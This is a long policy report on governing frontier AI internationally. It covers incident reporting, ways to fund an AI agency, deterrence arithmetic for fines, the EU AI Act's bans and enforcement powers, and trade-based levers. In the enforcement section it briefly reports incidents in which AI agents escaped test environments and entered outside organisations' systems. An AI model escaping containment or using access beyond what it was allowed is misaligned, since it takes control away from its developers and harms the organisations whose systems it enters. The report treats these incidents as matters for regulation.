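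Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, prefers to start smaller. After an online meeting of the call's signatories in October, he proposed that interested countries run a trial of secure ways to share reports, including reports of near misses, as is done in aviation (The Independent Singapore). The American system for pilots' reports suggests a way to encourage people to take part. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot fine anybody, has received the reports and removed the names. The aviation regulator usually waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI office could use the same arrangement for near misses, but require by law that serious breaches like the Australian one be reported and fine those who fail to do so.

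The reports would also have to be comparable. In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which lists 29 details to record, seven of them essential. The Future Society (2026) built on the OECD's work at its Athens meeting, where one of two priorities was the institutions needed to prevent and prepare for serious incidents. Costa Rica wants governments to agree on shared terms and compatible incident reports before the UN's 2027 dialogue, according to a UN transcript.

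The early warnings in the Paris Declaration are voluntary, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, argued that such promises would not work without regulators to follow them up (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). For incident reporting, a regulator would need to ask developers why reports came late and check for unreported incidents. Even a small office could ask about late reports, but finding unreported incidents would require access to the developer's logs.

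## Who would pay for a standing body

An office that only chases late incident reports might need to pay a few dozen staff. An agency that inspects data centres and tests frontier models would need a budget closer to the IAEA's. Governments have so far given the UN's AI bodies no budget of their own. When they created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, they asked the secretary-general to support both "within existing resources" (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). They also encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate, on condition that the gifts are public.

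In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026), a South African journalist pointed out to António Guterres that the UN expected to run out of money in July. Guterres answered that a purpose of global interest would attract funding, and that member states would pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules.

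The panel's support staff come from the UN's technology office, the ITU and UNESCO, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Its first report named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation set up by eBay's founder. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the panel's report gave no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from in-kind support. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the panel costs or whether it could survive the loss of one donor.

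### What comparable bodies cost

| Body | Money | Year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No published total | 2026 | Borrowed staff and voluntary gifts |
| IPCC, the climate panel | Under CHF 10 million | Typical recent year | Voluntary gifts, plus support from two UN agencies |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Typical recent year | National taxes |
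| IAEA regular budget | €442.1 million | 2026 | Approved, though many members pay late |
| UN regular budget | $3.45 billion | 2026 | Approved, with $1.46 billion of dues unpaid at the end of September |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | About $91 billion | 2025 | Capital investment, already spent |

The IAEA budgets €171.4 million for verification, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Alphabet invests about that much in less than a day. Most of its investment goes into servers and data centres, which also run its search engine and cloud business, so the total overstates its spending on AI. In February 2026 the company forecast that it would invest roughly twice as much that year.

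An inspector can spend far less than the company it inspects. The British institute tests the most advanced models on a budget of about a thousandth of Alphabet's investment. But an AI agency would have to hire from the same small group of engineers as the leading companies, which pay many times what the UN does, so its cost per inspector would probably be higher than the IAEA's.

### Five ways to raise the money

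| Source | Who sets the amount | Example | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues | Members together, by a fixed scale | UN regular budget, IAEA | Large members pay late, and budgets stay flat |
| Voluntary gifts | Each donor | IPCC | A donor can stop at any time |
| Earmarked trust funds | Each donor, who also picks the purpose | Much of the World Health Organization's work | Programmes follow the donors' interests |
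| Industry fees | A price list or formula | World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | The body depends on the companies it deals with |
| Levies | A treaty formula applied to a product | International oil-spill compensation funds | Governments have to report accurately |

Countries accept a legal obligation to pay assessed dues when they join a body, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). Dues give the body's staff some independence, because a government that dislikes one report cannot lawfully cut its payment. But members also decide the total. The IAEA's staff proposed a 2026–2027 budget that kept pace with inflation, but members froze the budget in cash terms, which cut €51 million from the proposal over two years. The agency already applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material, and it has to find donors for €159.4 million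 of operational work in 2026 that dues do not cover.

Voluntary contributions can be enough to fund a small body. In 2017 the first Trump administration stopped paying the IPCC, which had long relied on American money for a large part of its budget. European governments, including Britain and France, made up the difference, which was only a few million dollars. In January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to leave or stop funding 66 organisations, including the IPCC. The loss should again be manageable because the panel's budget is small, though American government scientists are harder to replace than the money.

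By 2022, members' dues had fallen to less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's budget, and donors tied most of the rest to particular programmes. That year members agreed to raise the share of dues to half over the following decade. The United States, the organisation's largest donor, left in January 2026. The organisation cut its budget for 2026–2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, even though the remaining members had agreed to pay higher dues.

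WIPO avoids this problem by charging for a service. Inventors who want patents in many countries pay it to process a single international application, and such fees bring in more than nine-tenths of its income. If a large member withheld its dues, WIPO would lose little of its income. An AI agency could charge for something companies want, such as a certificate that many countries accept. Companies are less likely to pay voluntarily for an inspection that might stop a product.

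A levy is compulsory, so it doesn't depend on the payer wanting anything from the body. Under the 1992 oil-spill convention, any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year has to contribute directly to an international compensation fund, and governments report the quantities. The closest equivalent for AI would be a levy on advanced chips, since few companies design them, but the United States would have to agree to it. Nvidia sold nearly $200 billion of data-centre products in the financial year that ended in January 2026, so a 0.1 percent levy on those sales alone would have raised almost $200 million.

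### When the largest members do not pay

The United States paid none of its UN dues in 2025, according to a UN official cited in The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says* (2026). By January 2026 it owed nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget. That figure included the bill for the new year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026).

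The UN's own rules made the shortfall worse. If its budget was 100 and a member that owed 22 paid nothing, the UN could spend only 78. Under a 75-year-old rule, it then had to treat the missing 22 as unspent money and credit it against all members' bills for the next year, including the bill of the member that had not paid. If the next year's budget was also 100, the UN could collect at most 78, or about 61 if the same member again paid nothing.

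On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly approved a change to the rule, as a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only money it actually has. Without the change, the UN would have had to give back $420 million, about an eighth of its regular budget, in January 2027, its controller explained in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The controller thought the only real solution was for members to pay in full.

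The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reported that the US administration notified Congress in August that it intended to pay that amount. The money arrived in September, along with $102 million for peacekeeping. At the end of that month the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its regular-budget debt is about nine-tenths of all unpaid regular dues.

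Some of the US peacekeeping debt would build up even under an administration friendly to the UN. A 1994 law caps American payments at 25 percent of the cost, while the UN's scale sets the American share at 26.15 percent. On a budget of $5.4 billion, that difference leaves about $62 million a year unpaid. Congress has to approve the money even when a treaty makes dues compulsory.

China is a smaller problem because it eventually pays. It transferred $641.4 million for the regular budget in September, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026), although the UN bills members early in the year and asks them to pay within 30 days. Only 55 members met that deadline in 2026.

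The UN's secretariat has since lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, and Guterres has proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). The UN also cut its 2025–2026 peacekeeping budget by 15 percent and its troops by a quarter because the United States cancelled peacekeeping money, according to the Better World Campaign's *United Nations Budget*. The campaign lobbies for American funding of the UN, so it has an interest in stressing the damage.

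The penalty for not paying UN dues has little effect on a great power. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, as Venezuela did when it owed $38 million, but the United States would keep its veto in the Security Council. The United States has also used its arrears to bargain. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million of old debts if the UN reduced the American share of its budget, and in December 2000 the Assembly lowered the maximum share any member pays from 25 to 22 percent. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, gave $34 million to cover the gap this left in the first year.

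American critics have a serious argument that UN funding is unfair. In testimony to a US House committee, Schaefer (2026) calculated that the UN charges the United States more for its regular and peacekeeping budgets than 184 other countries combined. The smallest contributors pay less than $40,000 and have the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund deal with this by giving larger contributors more votes. An AI agency could do the same, but smaller countries would then have less reason to accept its decisions.

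The IAEA, the usual model for an AI agency, has a similar problem. The United States and China together provide about 45 percent of its budget, and both increasingly pay late, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put the IAEA's outstanding dues at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025. Even so, its inspectors made about as many field checks in 2025 as in 2024. Dues can fund an inspectorate for decades if the largest members eventually pay.

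### Dividing a $200 million budget

If governments created an AI agency with a budget of $200 million, close to what the IAEA spends on verification, they could divide the cost as the UN does. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each member's share of the UN's regular budget for 2025 to 2027. It starts from national income, reduces the shares of poorer and heavily indebted countries, and limits each share to between 0.001 percent and 22 percent. Only the United States reaches the maximum.

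Each country's bill is its percentage multiplied by $200 million. If some countries stay out, the others' bills rise proportionally to cover the missing share. Without the United States, for example, Japan would pay $13.9 million ÷ 0.78, or $17.8 million.

| Member | UN share | Everyone joins | United States stays out | United States and China stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $44.0m | | |
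| China | 20.004% | $40.0m | $51.3m | |
| Japan | 6.930% | $13.9m | $17.8m | $23.9m |
| Germany | 5.692% | $11.4m | $14.6m | $19.6m |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $8.0m | $10.2m | $13.8m |
| India | 1.106% | $2.2m | $2.8m | $3.8m |
| Kenya | 0.037% | $74,000 | $95,000 | $128,000 |
| A country at the minimum | 0.001% | $2,000 | $2,600 | $3,400 |

The United States and China would provide $84 million, or 42 percent. If both stayed out, the other members' contributions would rise by 72 percent. These sums are still small for a rich country, and Britain already spends several times $13.8 million on its own institute. A group without the two leading AI powers could therefore afford an agency of this size, but the agency would have no access to most of the companies it was meant to inspect.

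If China joined and the United States did not, China would owe about 26 percent, more than the UN's maximum rate. Beijing might refuse to pay that much, or it might welcome the influence that came with paying. Either way, the American decision would affect both the agency's income and who leads it.

Late payment would leave the agency short of cash even if every country joined. The agency would spend about $16.7 million a month. If the other 191 members paid in January, and the United States and China waited until September, as they did for the UN in 2026, the other members' $116 million would run out at the end of July. A reserve of $84 million, built up before the agency hired its inspectors, would cover the delay. If the United States refused to pay at all, the reserve would cover its share for less than two years.

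The IAEA's method of setting dues could make an AI agency's bills easier for poorer countries to accept. It calculates dues for safeguards separately from those for the rest of its work, with a lower "shielded" rate for some members. An AI agency could likewise charge rich states more for inspections, since most data centres are on their territory.

### A fee on frontier developers

The European Union already charges technology companies for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission estimates each year what it costs to supervise very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It divides the cost among them, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income for the previous year. The first round raised about €45 million.

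The cap applies to profit, which makes it a poor fit for AI. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made about $294 billion in profit in their latest financial years ending by December 2025, so 0.05 percent would have come to at most $147 million. OpenAI and Anthropic lost money in 2025 and would have paid nothing, though their models are among those an agency would most want to test.

A fee on revenue would avoid this. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $885 billion in the same years, so an agency could raise $200 million from them with a fee of about 0.023 percent, or 23 cents on every $1,000. Alphabet would pay about $91 million, Microsoft $64 million and Meta $45 million. OpenAI, with reported revenue of about $13 billion, would add another $3 million at the same rate.

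The fee on total revenue would be cheap for the companies, but it would depend more on their size than on the risks they create. Alphabet, for example, earns most of its revenue from advertising. A fee on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but auditors would have to decide how much of a search engine's income counts as AI. A fee on training compute would fit the agency's purpose better, but it would give developers a reason to under-report the training runs the agency most needs to know about.

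A fee doesn't remove the dependence on Washington either. Congress would no longer have to approve the money each year, but all of these companies are American, and the Trump administration has threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology firms. Governments could collect the fee as a condition of selling in their markets, as the EU does. A developer would find it hard to give up the markets of a coalition that included the EU, Japan and India.

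Meta and TikTok challenged the European fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong type of legal act to set the method for calculating it. The court kept the existing fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake. An international agency would have fewer legal powers to fix a bad formula, so its founding treaty should contain the formula.

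The most common objection is that a regulator funded by industry will go easy on the companies that fund it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision is a bad precedent. It relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and some lenders could choose their regulator by changing their legal form. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the office's supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, which provided more than a tenth of the office's revenue, failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office soon afterwards.

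Much of the damage came from the banks' ability to leave. A regulator that loses income when a bank changes its charter has a reason to please that bank. Several rules could prevent the same thing in an AI agency:

- Every developer above a threshold pays, and cannot choose another inspector.
- The treaty fixes the formula, and member states set the budget without negotiating it with the companies.
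- The money goes into a common pool, so no inspector's salary depends on one developer.
- Staff declare their interests, stay out of cases that involve former employers, and wait for a period before they join a developer.

The European Medicines Agency gets about nine-tenths of its income from fees and publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt similar disclosure, along with a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled contributions and a firewall between its scientists and the UN office that runs its secretariat. They propose these measures because the panel is funded mostly by governments, which can have an interest in the contents of the reports they pay for.

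Foundations are another source of money independent of governments. Knight argues that philanthropy can support independent evaluation where neither markets nor governments will. But many large foundations, including the Omidyar fund, got their money from the technology industry. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar grants.

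None of these rules would stop subtler influence, such as an inspector's hope of a job at a company they inspect. Still, a compulsory fee paid into a pool creates less dependence on the companies than the White House accord, under which each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

### Paying poorer countries to take part

Most governments have no frontier developers to tax and little to gain from an agency that inspects other countries' companies. Proposals to fund AI skills and computing power in these countries are partly meant to give them a reason to join.

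The largest proposal is a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion, which he described as less than 1 percent of one technology company's yearly revenue (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). That is accurate for a company of Alphabet's size. At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, he still spoke of the fund as something he had proposed (WAM, 2026), so governments had not set up a fund to receive the money nine months after he named the target.

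The UN-supported network of training centres already has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, though Guterres gave no budget for it. According to Xinhua, the Bridgetown participants also wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI processors.

At about $31,000 a chip, the price in MIRI's example, the whole $3 billion would buy roughly 96,000 H100s. That is less than a third of the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^27 operations, and spending on buildings, electricity and staff would leave money for fewer chips. There would still be plenty for testing existing models or adapting them to local languages. Sharing chips suits this work because a university that needs 500 for a month does not need to own them.

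Regional pools also need rules about who can use them. The EU's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, divides computing time broadly according to who paid for the machines. If Bridgetown's pools did the same, the poorest countries would get the least time. American export controls could also stop a pool from buying the best chips, so the donors would need Washington's cooperation even if the United States gave no money.

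The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that payments can bring reluctant countries into a treaty. The 1987 agreement gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. China and India still stayed out. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and China and India wanted affordable refrigerators for their people.

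In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. The American government had opposed it until shortly before, partly because it feared a precedent for climate change. Rich members would pay in proportion to their UN dues. The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

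The fund pays only the extra cost of complying, for example the difference in cost between keeping an old refrigerator factory and converting it to a safer chemical. An executive committee of seven rich and seven developing countries approves the projects. If it has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone.

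Later agreements tied payments to results. In 1999 the fund promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories over about ten years, paid in yearly instalments that each depended on audits of its production. Many agreements also reduce the grant if a country exceeds its limits.

By the early 2020s rich members had paid more than $4 billion into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, though Russia and some other former Soviet states had left early contributions unpaid. For 2024 to 2026 the members agreed on $965 million, the largest three-year budget so far. Every UN member has joined the protocol. The fund was not the only reason, since the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and industry found affordable substitutes.

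The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to what donors would gain. In 1990 China and India were about to become large producers of CFCs, so rich countries were paying to protect their own people. Few of the countries that would draw on the UN's fund are close to building a frontier model, and China, which might have been the main recipient thirty years ago, is now one of the two leading powers in AI. Donors would gain more by funding countries that host large data centres or lie on chip-smuggling routes.

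The costs are also harder to define. An engineer can estimate the cost of converting a factory, but no equivalent figure exists for making a country's AI safe. An AI fund could start with items that have a price, such as a computer security team, an office that receives incident reports, or time on a regional pool of computers. It could then provide support in instalments, as the earlier fund does. A country would get its first year of computing time when it joined, and the second year's after auditors checked that its incident office was working and its chip records matched the machines in its data centres.

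## What happens when a red line is crossed

A fund can withhold an instalment from a country that breaks its promises, but this only works on countries that receive money. The United States and China would be donors if they took part, so an agreement that covers them needs other penalties and somebody willing to impose them.

### Whom a penalty can reach

| Target | Who can act | Usual penalties |
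|---|---|---|
| A state | Other states, alone or through an organisation | Trade restrictions, sanctions, loss of votes or benefits |
| A company | Regulators and courts where it is based or sells | Fines, orders to change a product, removal from the market |
| A person | National courts; governments and the UN for sanctions lists | Prison, personal fines, frozen assets, travel bans |

Treaties mostly bind states, so they reach companies and people through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires each member to make it a crime for its citizens to do what the treaty forbids. An AI treaty could copy this requirement, but its effect would depend on whether the developer's government wanted to prosecute.

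Penalties on individuals address a weakness of corporate fines, which shareholders pay even if the executive who made the decision has left. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress made chief executives sign their companies' accounts, and an executive who wilfully signs false ones faces up to 20 years in prison. Governments could do the same for AI safety reports, though executives might then discourage staff from putting doubts in writing.

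### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a penalty deters a calculating offender when its expected cost exceeds the gain from the offence:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. If a company stands to gain $100 million and has a one-in-four chance of being punished, the penalty has to exceed $400 million to deter it.

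In practice *p* is the product of several probabilities, because a regulator has to notice the breach, prove it, and defend the penalty in court. If each step succeeds half the time, *p* is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, and the penalty has to be more than eight times the gain to deter a breach. The checks in an agreement therefore matter as much as the size of its fines.

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so no fine could match the harm from an engineered pandemic. For capabilities that could cause harm on that scale, a regulator needs the power to block a model before its release.

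### The prohibitions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example of AI red lines with penalties attached. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that:

- manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- score people on their behaviour or character, leading to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
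- build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- use biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identify people in public spaces in real time for the police, with exceptions such as searches for missing persons.

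The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that lawmakers adopted in July, added two more bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material. The bans show how a legislature can prohibit a harmful output without prohibiting the underlying ability. Developers may build a system technically capable of producing such images, but they may not put it on the market if it is meant for that purpose, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using an AI system to make such material.

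Lawmakers could write a line on biological weapons in the same form. A developer could keep a model with extensive biological knowledge, but could not release it if it reliably gave dangerous help. Regulators would still have to judge which safeguards are adequate, but they would be assessing a specific product rather than interpreting a broad statement.

None of the Act's current bans concerns a frontier capability such as self-replication. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must instead assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

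### Who enforces the Act, and with what

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines.

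| Breach | Highest fine for a large company |
|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent, whichever is higher |
| Misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1 percent, whichever is higher |

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had three main powers over model developers (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, including through its source code, and require changes. In the extreme case it can restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal from the European market, wherever the developer is based (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing a demand for documents or access at 1 percent of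 turnover, but Article 101 of the Act sets it at 3 percent, the same as for other breaches.

The amendment gave the Office new powers over the AI systems it supervises. Officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also make a company's offer to change its conduct binding. A company that refuses an inspection or breaks a commitment can face a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. The Office can recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules, but fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office doesn't gain from imposing larger ones.

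The right of entry covers only premises inside the EU, so inspectors must ask for access to a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou. They can punish a refusal with a fine or exclusion from the EU market.

The amendment also delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An international regime could easily meet the same problem, since its rules and inspectors would have to be ready on the day it began.

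The chance of catching a violation depends on staff and information. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites the research group Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 staff by 2030. Insiders can report anonymously in any EU language. Ordinary users have a complaints tool, but it requires them to identify themselves and does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Only companies that build on someone else's model can use the complaints channel for those rules.

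### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal questions within a month of gaining its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, and *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. A second group, about 20 companies according to Virkkunen and more than 30 according to Mondaq, received questions about copyright and training data.

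The most important case is the summer's escapes, when an OpenAI agent entered Hugging Face's systems and Anthropic's models entered those of three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the investigation. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission had announced no fine by early December.

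Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official conceded in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the European market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission. The companies can reply that they meant the tests to stay in closed environments.

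If the companies win, the main law with large penalties would not cover a loss of control during testing, which is when several of the known escapes happened. An AI treaty could avoid this by starting the developer's duties at training, as the Paris Declaration's clause on shutdown mechanisms does.

### What a fine would mean for OpenAI

Fines under the Act are based on the preceding financial year's revenue, so a fine imposed on OpenAI in 2026 would use its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. The highest fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be 3 percent of that, or about $390 million.

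If OpenAI skipped a required safety assessment to release a model three months early, and the model raised its revenue by a fifth during those months, it would gain $650 million on annual revenue of $13 billion. If the EU accounts for a fifth of that revenue, six months out of the EU market would cost OpenAI $1.3 billion. Both fifths are assumptions, and the $650 million overstates the profit because it ignores the cost of serving customers.

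| Penalty if caught | Cost to OpenAI | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine for a general-purpose model | $390 million | Over 100 percent, so it cannot deter |
| Highest fine for a banned practice | $910 million | 71 percent |
| Highest model fine and six months out of the EU market | $1.69 billion | 38 percent |

On these numbers, OpenAI would be better off breaking the rule even if it were certain to receive the maximum model fine. Losing the market matters more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam made a similar point to Help Net Security in August. He predicted that corrective orders would outnumber large fines in the first year and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

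Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $403 billion, so under the same rule its 3 percent fine could reach about $12 billion. A 6 percent chance of paying that would outweigh a gain of $650 million. A fine based on total revenue therefore deters a conglomerate more than a specialised AI company, even if the specialised company's models are more dangerous. OpenAI's maximum fine will grow with its revenue, but so will its gain from an early release.

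Actual fines are usually well below the maximum and take time to impose. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. American penalties are smaller. California's law on frontier developers allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would be trivial in this example.

### Conditions on entering a market

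Governments that want to influence developers outside their jurisdiction have four main levers.

| Lever | Who must cooperate | Cost to the enforcer | Reach over a US developer its government backs | Reach over a Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | A few large markets | Users lose products; tariffs in return | Moderate, because foreign sales matter | Weak, because most sales are domestic and many models are free to download |
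| Trade bans on non-members | Most of the world's large economies | Lost trade with everyone outside | Weak while the US stays out | Weak while China stays out |
| Denial of chips | The US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Lost sales; retaliation over raw materials | Almost none | Moderate, but falling as China makes its own |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 members, and no veto | Lost trade with the target | None | None |

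The EU already uses the first lever. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers developers who sell models in Europe even if they are based elsewhere. Emmanuel Macron wants to go further. He told the Bridgetown summit in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Declaration before entering markets, dpa-AFX reported.

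If Japan, Canada and Britain joined the EU in imposing such a condition, a developer that refused it would lose far more than its European sales. But regulators could not apply the principles until the signatories finish the common evaluation framework they promised, because there is no agreed test that a model could fail. A condition that required only a signature would be easy to meet and change little.

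Italy has tried excluding both an American and a Chinese developer. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to personal data being used in training, and an age check. In January 2025 the same authority acted against DeepSeek, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download its models' weights.

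OpenAI wanted Italian customers and could satisfy the regulator at little expense. Exclusion from a market would probably work less well if compliance meant abandoning a model, or if the company expected its government to retaliate. It can also hurt the country that imposes it. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-processing models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, so the rules also disadvantaged European users and businesses.

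### Certifying whole countries

The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would make countries, instead of companies, meet conditions for market access. Members could put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to them. A country might have to adopt both measures to be certified, so uncertified countries would lose more trade with each new member.

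Aviation has a working system for enforcing international standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in September 2023. Even well-run airlines were affected, which gave the whole industry a reason to press its government to fix the problem.

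Two things made this easier than it would be for AI. An aircraft needs permission to land, whereas a car designed with help from an uncertified model looks like any other car. The enforcer was also much larger than the country it downgraded. If a future AI organisation refused to certify the United States, its members would have to restrict products from a country whose software runs much of their economies. The US government might reasonably doubt that they would, in which case the threat would add little to *p*.

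Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, argues that international bodies can compel cooperation only when they control a bottleneck, as the International Monetary Fund does with loans. She suggests making application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model, the bottleneck for AI. Providers of powerful models would register their APIs under a contract with a new organisation, and those that broke its rules could lose access. This fits models that companies sell through the cloud, but it would do little about models that people run on their own computers or that developers use internally. Bayer acknowledges that a powerful system could also act through people without an API.

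### Trade bans under the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty is the best-known case of trade restrictions supporting an environmental agreement. Its members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. South Korea, which exported such products, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the threat to its trade.

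The bans were credible because the protocol could enter into force only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A country that stayed out therefore lost access to most of the market, while members lost little by excluding it. An AI agreement without the United States and China would instead leave out most of the frontier industry. A similar entry condition, perhaps based on shares of advanced computing power, would keep members from bearing the treaty's burden alone, but would also let either country prevent it from taking effect.

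The Montreal Protocol's history also suggests that AI would be hard to track through supply chains. Its members considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, partly because customs officers could not detect how a product had been made. Customs officers would have the same difficulty with most goods that companies design or manage with AI.

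### Objections from trade law

The usual legal objection to banning products from uncertified countries is that World Trade Organization rules forbid members to discriminate between trading partners or to ban imports without a recognised reason. Such a ban appears to do both, since it would treat identical products differently because of the policies of the governments they come under. AI that customers use over the internet falls under separate rules on services, which can raise similar problems.

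Supporters reply that the rules contain exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life and for national security. Their best precedent is the dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, because officials had in effect demanded that other countries copy the American programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then accepted comparably effective programmes and offered to negotiate with the other countries. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system.

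An AI certification scheme would be more likely to survive a challenge under world trade rules if it accepted different national methods that reached the same level of safety, gave each country a fair hearing, and relied on international standards. The Montreal Protocol let members treat a non-member as a member if the non-member's data showed that it was complying. Nobody has formally challenged the protocol's trade bans under world trade rules.

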